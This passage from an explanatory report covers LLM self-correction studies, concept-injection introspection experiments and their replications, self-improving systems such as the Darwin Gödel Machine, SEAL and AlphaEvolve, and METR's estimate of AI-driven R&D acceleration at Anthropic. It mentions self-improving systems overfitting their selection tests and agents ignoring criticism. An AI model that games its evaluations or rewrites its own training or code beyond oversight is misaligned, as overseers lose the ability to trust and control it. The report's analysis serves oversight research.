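| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Access to the right answer makes the test misleading because the model never revises an answer that was already right, so each extra attempt can only raise the score. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the remaining options, twice if necessary, would go from 75.8% to 87.9% without finding any errors by itself. That increase is most of GPT-3.5's apparent gain.

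*Reflexion* used correct answers in this way for some of its reasoning tests. For programming, it used test results, which is more realistic because working programmers have them too, but relying on them isn't self-correction.

A different problem with *Self-Refine* is that its instructions for reviewing a draft described the task more fully than its instructions for writing one. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first request, the model's first draft scored 81.8%, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%. They also had several copies of a model debate their answers to school mathematics questions. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

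The arithmetic of reviewing works against accurate models. If a model is right with probability *a*, fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *as*

If a model is right 90% of the time and, when revising its answers, changes 2% of the right ones to wrong ones, it loses 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. To break even, it has to fix 18% of its wrong answers, so it must distinguish the answers that need changing from those that don't. Finding the error seemed to be the main difficulty. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) reported that models could correct a mistake in their reasoning once someone told them where it was.

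*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model on its own attempts at solving problems. The model tries each problem twice, without learning in between whether its first answer was right. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose 4.4 points from the first attempt to the second, which the researchers called the first significantly positive result of its kind. On programming problems from a collection the model hadn't trained on, accuracy rose 12.2 points.

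Most of the improvement in mathematics came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of right answers it changed this way fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 9.5% to 14.5%.

### Second thoughts in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write "wait" and return to an earlier step without being asked, but these reflections are of limited use. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found that only 30–40% of them were valid in early reasoning models. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflection after a model's first complete answer confirmed that answer, and that whether the final answer was right depended mainly on whether the first one was. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

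But *First Try Matters* counted only what happened after a model had reached an answer, and useful corrections may come earlier. When researchers in *FoE* (2026) inserted a hint that something had gone wrong, a model made a real correction 67.1% of the time while still working on its first solution, but less than 5% of the time in later solutions. In those later solutions, it usually changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and in 31.1% of cases it changed nothing.

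Backtracking seemed more helpful in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied models that reason through internal states instead of written text. The base version switched answers on 32% of questions and was more accurate on those questions than on the rest. In 72% of switches, it abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question's wording, compared with 25% expected by chance. This pattern is consistent with the model rejecting a superficial match after more thought, though questions that prompt a switch may also differ in difficulty.

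Models are also worse at noticing errors in their own text than in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same mistake either in a model's own partly written answer or in text from someone else. Its "blind spot" measure is roughly the share of errors that a model would catch in someone else's text but misses in its own. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%.

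Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors but didn't check for them unprompted. Training may explain this, because models trained on few examples of people correcting themselves rarely write the words that begin a correction. However, every answer in the test contains a mistake, so a model that changed its answer whenever it read "Wait" would do well. The early self-correction studies share this weakness. To be useful, adding "Wait" would also have to leave correct answers unchanged.

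### Injecting concepts into a model

A model could do better at finding errors if it had some access to the processes that produced them. In October 2025, in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), the company announced experiments suggesting that its models sometimes do. The full account, by Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a technique called concept injection:

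1. Lindsey asked a model to talk about a word such as "dust" and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works.
2. He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing dust.
3. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one.
4. On some trials he added the dust pattern to the model's activations while it read the question and answered.
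5. Another model marked the answers. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and name the concept, and it had to report the thought before writing the word itself.

The timing matters because a model that had already written about dust could work out what was happening by reading its own answer, as an outsider could. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation.

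Opus 4.1 usually failed even when Lindsey told it about the injections. Errors in real work come without such a warning, and when Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary error detection, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to have checked the word against a representation, in its earlier activations, of what it was about to write.

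### Replications and objections

Two groups found similar effects in models whose weights are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, with no false alarms in a few dozen trials. But neither model named the right concept more than about 14% of the time at any layer. Nearly three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then make up what it is.

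Qwen's answers also depended on the question. Even at a layer and strength where the original effect looked robust, an injection led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often, but some of those reports may come from a general tendency to claim strange experiences.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of how Gemma 3 27B detects a disturbance. Features in earlier layers respond to the disturbance and switch off later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". This mechanism was missing after pretraining and appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Models also seem to report fewer disturbances than they can detect. When the researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero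 to 7.3%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the reports depend on internal activity but question whether models can tell that someone has altered that activity. They added trials in which they injected no concept and only told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. If the models detect only that something is unusual, that would explain both results. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude model, which is not available outside Anthropic.

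Success on such tests may also require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. OLMo 3 32B, with only pretraining and its extensions, was right 89.6% of the time at the best setting they tried. But even before pretraining, when the model's weights were random, a simple classifier could locate the disturbance from the model's activations 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The information is so easy to recover that a model could report it without any wider ability to inspect its own reasoning.

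A general alarm would still be useful in research if it went off when the model made a mistake. None of these experiments tested whether it does. An injected concept is a large disturbance from outside, but a model's activations may be normal when it makes a wrong inference in a proof.

The experiments also don't show that a model is conscious. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, and its report would be accurate and depend on its internal state, yet few people would conclude that it had experiences. Lindsey says his work doesn't address subjective experience and warns that models may invent details of how an injected thought feels. A model's failure to report a state isn't evidence against consciousness either. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a representation of pain that changed a model's behaviour, but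 its reports of pain exceeded those in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

### The cost of undetected errors in research

Suppose a research project takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If it never notices an error, the whole project will be sound only 36% of the time. Finding and repairing two-thirds of its errors raises that to 71%, and repairing nine-tenths raises it to 90%. Better self-correction can therefore let an agent work unsupervised for much longer, even if it is no better at the individual steps.

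An agent needs to recognise its own errors when a computer can't check the result, such as when it has to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, or whether a comparison was fair. If its confidence is unreliable, either a person has to review all of these decisions or later experiments will build on the wrong ones. A model that trains on its own outputs may also learn its confident mistakes and carry them into the next generation.

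A simple remedy for the blind spot is to give the work to a fresh copy of the model as though someone else had written it. This could catch many slips, but copies of one model tend to share misconceptions, and some research agents have ignored even explicit criticism of their papers. It also helps if a model has a rough sense of which ideas are promising. GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved more conjectures per attempt if it had worked only on those it rated most highly. But an agent that can rank its ideas may still be unable to tell when one has failed.

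### When people could stop checking everything

A company could test whether a model is ready to review its own research by using several hundred of the company's finished but unpublished projects with known outcomes. The model would repeat each project from the original question, without access to the results. It would then review its conclusions, change any it judged wrong and give a confidence level for each. The company would include projects unlike those used to train the model. It would also use the same amount of computing power on independent attempts without a review, to see whether the review was worth the computing power it used.

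Suppose the model was at least 95% confident in half of its conclusions, and about 95% of those were right, even on the unfamiliar projects. Suppose its reviews also fixed many more errors than they introduced and helped more than the independent attempts. People could then check only the other half. If its confident conclusions were instead wrong as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts about the conjectures, people would have to check everything, and the company could use new results only as fast as its staff could review them.

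## Systems that rewrite their own training or code

AI systems already improve parts of themselves with little supervision when a computer can check the results. They repeatedly propose a change, test it, keep it if it scores better, and build on what they kept. Each system can change only some of its parts, and the parts it can't change limit how much it can improve.

| System (all 2025) | What it changes | What stays fixed |
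|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A model's weights, using problems the model writes | The program that checks answers, the kinds of problem, the training algorithm |
| SEAL | A model's weights, using study notes the model writes | The way training updates the weights, the test questions |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of a programming agent | The model's weights, the benchmark, the rule for choosing which agent to modify |
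| AlphaEvolve | A program that someone wants to improve | The models that suggest changes, the scoring program, the goal |

### Training on problems the model wrote

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, STaR, in 2022. A language model answered questions and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. People still had to supply the questions and the correct answers.

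Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write the problems too. Their training works roughly like this:

1. The model writes a short Python program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program twice, to check that it works and gives the same output each time.
3. The model solves problems with one part missing. It predicts the output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program that fits several examples.
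4. The computer checks the answers by running code.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for right answers and for writing problems of a useful difficulty.

The model earns a reward of 1 − *s* for writing a problem, where *s* is the share of its own attempts at the problem that succeed. It earns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A problem that it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. As the model improves, it has to write harder problems to earn the same reward.

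The researchers supplied one example, a program that returns its input. A coding model with 7 billion weights then raised its average score on code and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 externally supplied problems, scored 48.6%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Training used 384 responses per step, or about 77,000 over 200 steps, not counting the extra attempts used to estimate difficulty.

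Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights and over 13 at 14 billion. This gives some support to the view that AI systems will soon improve themselves. But these were all Qwen models, which can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from training on ordinary mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues reported in July 2026 that similar training loops had become standard in the industry.

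### Models that write their own study notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists some of its implications. A training program updates the model's weights using the passage and the list, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers tried five lists for each passage and used reinforcement learning to make the model write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

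| What the model trained on | Accuracy after one passage (%) | Accuracy after 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The 7-billion-weight model thus learned to write slightly more useful notes for itself than a much larger model wrote for it. Testing each list of notes took 30–45 seconds because it required updating and examining a copy of the model. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five lists per passage, would take four to six hours if the tests ran one after another, and further rounds brought little improvement.

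In a second experiment, a much smaller model chose its own training settings from a menu before attempting ARC puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, and they had picked ones that could be solved with settings designed by people.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which follows up on SEAL with a newer model, acknowledges that both it and SEAL let the model choose only training data and settings. People still design the update method, though a model could in principle write any program for updating itself.

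### Agents that edit their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its code only after proving that the change would help. Proving this is impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

The first agent was a simple programming agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, an agent reads the records of its attempts at programming tasks, suggests a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version attempts 10 tasks, then more if it does well. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of agents that may become parents in later rounds. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely parents, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.

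After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, or $275 per new agent. The agents' changes to themselves included better tools for viewing and editing files, and the ability to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

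Later systems score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, but the systems used different models, so the scores don't show which self-improvement method works better.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor that goes furthest in changing its own method. The original system used fixed instructions, written by people, to turn an agent's failures into a suggestion for improving it. A hyperagent can rewrite this step too. On tasks it had not trained on, its accuracy at predicting whether a conference accepted a paper rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing system designed by people. The starting score of zero exaggerates the gain, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Hyperagents also learned to design better rewards for training a simulated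 robot, raising the score from 0.060 to 0.372.

When the researchers adapted the older system to these two tasks by hand, it scored 59% and 0.348, which were not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' scores. Hyperagents therefore did about as well without people having to customise them, but they haven't yet been shown to do better.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's own models

AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs and uses language models to alter some of the better ones. Another program, usually supplied by the user, scores each new version, and the scores determine which programs the models alter next.

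Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its system found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on an algorithm from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it 20% of the time. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

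AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. The code became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The improvement took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. This is a feedback loop, but a weak one. The figures imply that the code accounted for only about 5% of training time, so that is the most that speeding it up could have saved. Halving the training time would take about 70 separate savings of 1%.

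Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the system in designing its AI chips, and that in two days it found better rules for managing a computer's cache, a task that had previously taken people months. The company also says that the payments firm Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are the company's own claims, but the general approach also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

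### Why the gains level off

A self-improving system gets better at whatever its test measures. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on Polyglot gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used to select agents but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, so about a third of the apparent gain came from luck or from features that suited those 50 tasks. A scoring program can also leave out something its author took for granted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards needed to guide it to valid solutions.

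One remedy is to keep part of the test secret. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², another self-editing agent, which keeps a change only after a hidden evaluation. Another remedy is to improve the test along with the agent. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a single run produces one agent that writes papers, another that reviews them and a third that reviews them adversarially. This could keep the test difficult as the writer improves, but someone still has to check that the reviewers prefer good papers.

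Gains also level off when a system loses variety. If it always builds on its latest version, one bad change can damage everything that follows. Removing the archive of earlier versions from hyperagents cut the typical score on paper review from 71% to zero, although results varied widely between runs. On robot rewards, the typical score fell from 0.372 to 0.116. An archive helps because a poor version may contain a useful idea. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, takes this further by favouring agents whose whole line of descendants looks promising.

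In systems that retrain their weights, loss of variety can become model collapse, in which each generation trains on the previous generation's output and gradually loses the rarer parts of the original data. Suppose a fact appears once in every thousand sentences of human text. If a model reproduces that frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it. Other rare facts can disappear the same way in every generation. Each generation can also learn the previous one's errors.

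*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites several studies in which training on recursively generated data or through self-play narrowed a model's range or made it worse. In SEAL, however, training a model on its own unfiltered notes raised its accuracy by about six points, even before it had learned to write better ones. The danger comes from repeating the process without new information. Mixing human text into each generation's training data keeps rare facts available. A checker such as Python removes many errors, but it doesn't restore variety, because a model can keep producing the same few correct solutions.

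Agents that edit only their code face a different limit, because the underlying model stays the same. When the researchers put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent, its SWE-bench score rose to 59.5% without further search. The newer model scored only 19% in the original agent, so the improved code also made a large difference. To get past the model's limits, the agent would have to improve the model's training, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues left for future work because of the computing power and complexity involved.

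### Lasting learning after deployment

Retraining a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when new training changes the weights they depend on. Zweiger and colleagues measured this by giving SEAL a series of passages, updating the model after each one and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it didn't collapse completely. They hadn't trained the model to retain what it learned, and they suggest penalising updates that damage earlier performance or restricting updates to changes that interfere less with old knowledge.

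A model can avoid forgetting if its weights stay fixed and it reads what it needs from its context (the text it can consider at once). The model in the SEAL experiment could understand the passages when they were in its context, so for facts like these a long context would have worked better than training. But a million-token context holds only about 750,000 words, which is less than 40 days of reading and conversation at 20,000 words a day.

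Written memories last longer if the model records the right details and retrieves them when they are relevant. They work well for a client's preferences or the reason for an earlier decision, but less well for skills that take practice, as Patel's saxophone example illustrates.

The 2026 results are strongest for learning stored outside a model's weights. Hyperagents developed persistent memory and ways of tracking their own performance, and these improvements remained useful in later runs and on different tasks. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 also depended on a memory system. Chen and colleagues found that agents can accumulate skills and experience from one task to the next. None of these results shows that a deployed model could update its weights for months while keeping its old skills. A company could compensate by regularly retraining its model on records of its work,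 but people would run each new training process, and the model would learn only as often as they retrained it.

### Whether the systems get better at improving

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to Good, but *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with the later definition, which requires a system to increase its capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. An agent whose SWE-bench score rises from 20% to 50% is a better programmer, but to show recursion, researchers also need to show that it is better at making the next agent.

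The *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiments provide some evidence that agents can get better at making improvements. Progress slowed much sooner when the original agent made all the changes than when improved agents made them. *Hyperagents* reports a more direct test. The researchers froze the part of a hyperagent that makes improvements and gave it 50 attempts to improve an agent that marks Olympiad mathematics solutions. The original improver typically produced no gain. Improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards produced large gains, although they had never worked on marking mathematics. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver rather than the task-solving code that came with it.

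This is probably the best evidence that such a system can get better at improving agents, but the test was easier than it sounds. The marking agent also started at zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An improver that had learned to fix formatting on paper review would have a large advantage, even if it had learned little else about improving agents. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

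*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes four levels of evidence, the highest of which is a controlled experiment showing that a revised improver produces better learning than the old one. The hyperagent test comes close to this for a single comparison. A decisive demonstration would need several generations of improvers, each given the same starting agent, the same computing power and a new set of tasks with hidden answers. If four successive improvers raised the agent's score by 5, 7, 10 and 14 points, the ability to improve would be growing. Gains of 5, 7, 7 and 7 would show that this ability had grown once and then stopped.

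The result would matter to forecasts of AI research only if the improvers also trained new models, rather than just rewriting the code around an old one. The researchers would need to record everything people did, because more AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. They would also need to give the original improver the same computing power for repeated attempts, in case extra attempts alone explained the gains.

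Absolute Zero and SEAL are recursive self-improvement in the sense that a model trains on its own outputs, with people supplying the checker or the questions. AlphaEvolve is recursive self-improvement in the sense that AI assists human researchers. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents come closest to the older idea of an AI rewriting itself, though they can't rewrite the model that does most of their reasoning. None of these systems does AI research without people or shows self-sustaining acceleration.

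## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Measuring how much AI helps a whole company is much harder than testing a self-editing agent, which a research team can do in a couple of weeks. Thousands of people at the company use AI for different parts of the work of developing a better model. The companies publish figures for how much code AI writes, how much more productive it makes individuals, and how much it speeds up research. The figure for code is usually the largest and the one for research speedup the smallest.

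### From faster code to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The researcher spends 40 days writing code, 30 deciding what to try and interpreting results, and 30 waiting for experiments to finish. Then an AI agent makes the coding ten times faster.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 days | 4 days | 10× |
| The researcher's own working time | 70 days | 34 days | 2.1× |
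| The whole project | 100 days | 64 days | 1.6× |

If coding takes up a share *c* of a project and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*k*)

The researcher could start a second project while she waits for experiments, but the two projects would then compete for the same chips.

The rate at which the company's models improve rises even less than the speed of research. If half of their yearly improvement comes from research and half from training on more chips, making research 1.6 times as fast makes overall improvement only about 1.3 times as fast. A tenfold gain in coding can therefore lead to only a modest increase in how fast models improve.

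Anthropic's best-known figure, the eightfold rise in code merged per person, belongs at the top of this table. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa nevertheless argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, the uplift from coding agents alone is more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

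Kwa's argument depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. A commenter on his note pointed out that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half of people's time, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise means either that researchers can substitute extra code for other effort, for example by running ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or that much of the code has little value. Kwa's assumption about quality rules out the second explanation. In one common model, where researchers keep spending half their time on coding, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Another comment describes a product development team that can now test more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

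### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An investigator can avoid some of these problems by measuring how fast the models improve and then asking why. METR did this for Anthropic and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

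No outside group had previously described access comparable to what Anthropic gave METR. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, computing power by type of training, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews. The agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

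METR's main measurement is how fast Anthropic's models improve on the AECI, the company's own capabilities index. Since October 2025 their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Taking more than the slope into account, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, though they still disagree about parts of it. They had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely because progress depends so much on growth in computing power. In the example above, where chips account for half of all progress, research would have to go three times as fast to double the overall pace.

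The most important points on METR's graph represent models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. Mowshowitz observes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change of pace before or after, could still explain the data for released models alone.

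### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could state its conclusions freely and disclose when a removal mattered to those conclusions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal.

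Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Naam calls the removals irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress, and points out that OpenAI has published much more about its own research.

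It is hard to guess whether the missing evidence would raise or lower a sceptical reader's estimate of the speedup. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to seem fast, but it had also promised stricter precautions once AI doubled its rate of progress, which gave it a reason to seem slower. METR had neither motive, and McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own.

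### Twice as fast as what?

An acceleration of 1.9 is a ratio, so it depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier years were unusually slow, and 14 points a year would have been normal, the index is rising only about 1.4 times as fast as normal.

METR's result depends on such choices. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam prefers a third explanation, that Anthropic was behind and much of its acceleration was catching up. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have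 shown to work, but it loses that advantage once it catches up.

The index also favours tasks with checkable answers. According to Infobae, METR gives this as one reason the estimate may be too high. If a company put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, its index could rise faster even if its models' ability to choose research questions improved no faster than before.

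The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, which an average over the whole year would hide. It also found that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work. The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is good, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above 1. The evidence that the pace has doubled is weaker, and weaker still for AI development as a whole.

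### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute does not explain the faster pace. It found that Anthropic's computing power kept growing after October 2025, but no faster than before.

Causes other than AI probably started the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or one research breakthrough could have made late 2025 unusually productive, but that none of these explains why the faster pace has lasted. METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate.

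The guess implies that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. That would be a large effect for any single tool.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute less of the acceleration to AI. As Naam summarises their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This doesn't flatly contradict METR, which excluded only a faster rise in training compute, because spending also buys researchers, data and chips for experiments. But METR had non-public figures for many of these inputs, so its estimate deserves more weight than one based on public data, though nobody can check it.

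Staff at Anthropic report far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide acceleration. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing its sample size, wording and coarse answers.

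Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a reported fourfold productivity gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who worked without AI but could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. Redwood, an AI safety research group, considered a gain that large very unlikely for Mythos. People who report such a gain may instead be thinking of the tasks AI is best at, or of work they would never have done by hand. If an engineer uses AI to make a chart in five minutes that would have taken her a day by hand, she has saved a day only if she would otherwise have made the chart.

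Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of research in August, up from under 1% in February, but the company used its own models to make the ratings. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest unaided, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the remaining 74%. Staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and that its fully independent contributions may soon matter more.

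### The August risk report and the doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company merged and that AI made its research significantly faster. It did not believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

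A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

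In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

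Anthropic changed its position within a week. It had warned in its share prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to say it had determined that the threshold was met. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, in the system card (safety test report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

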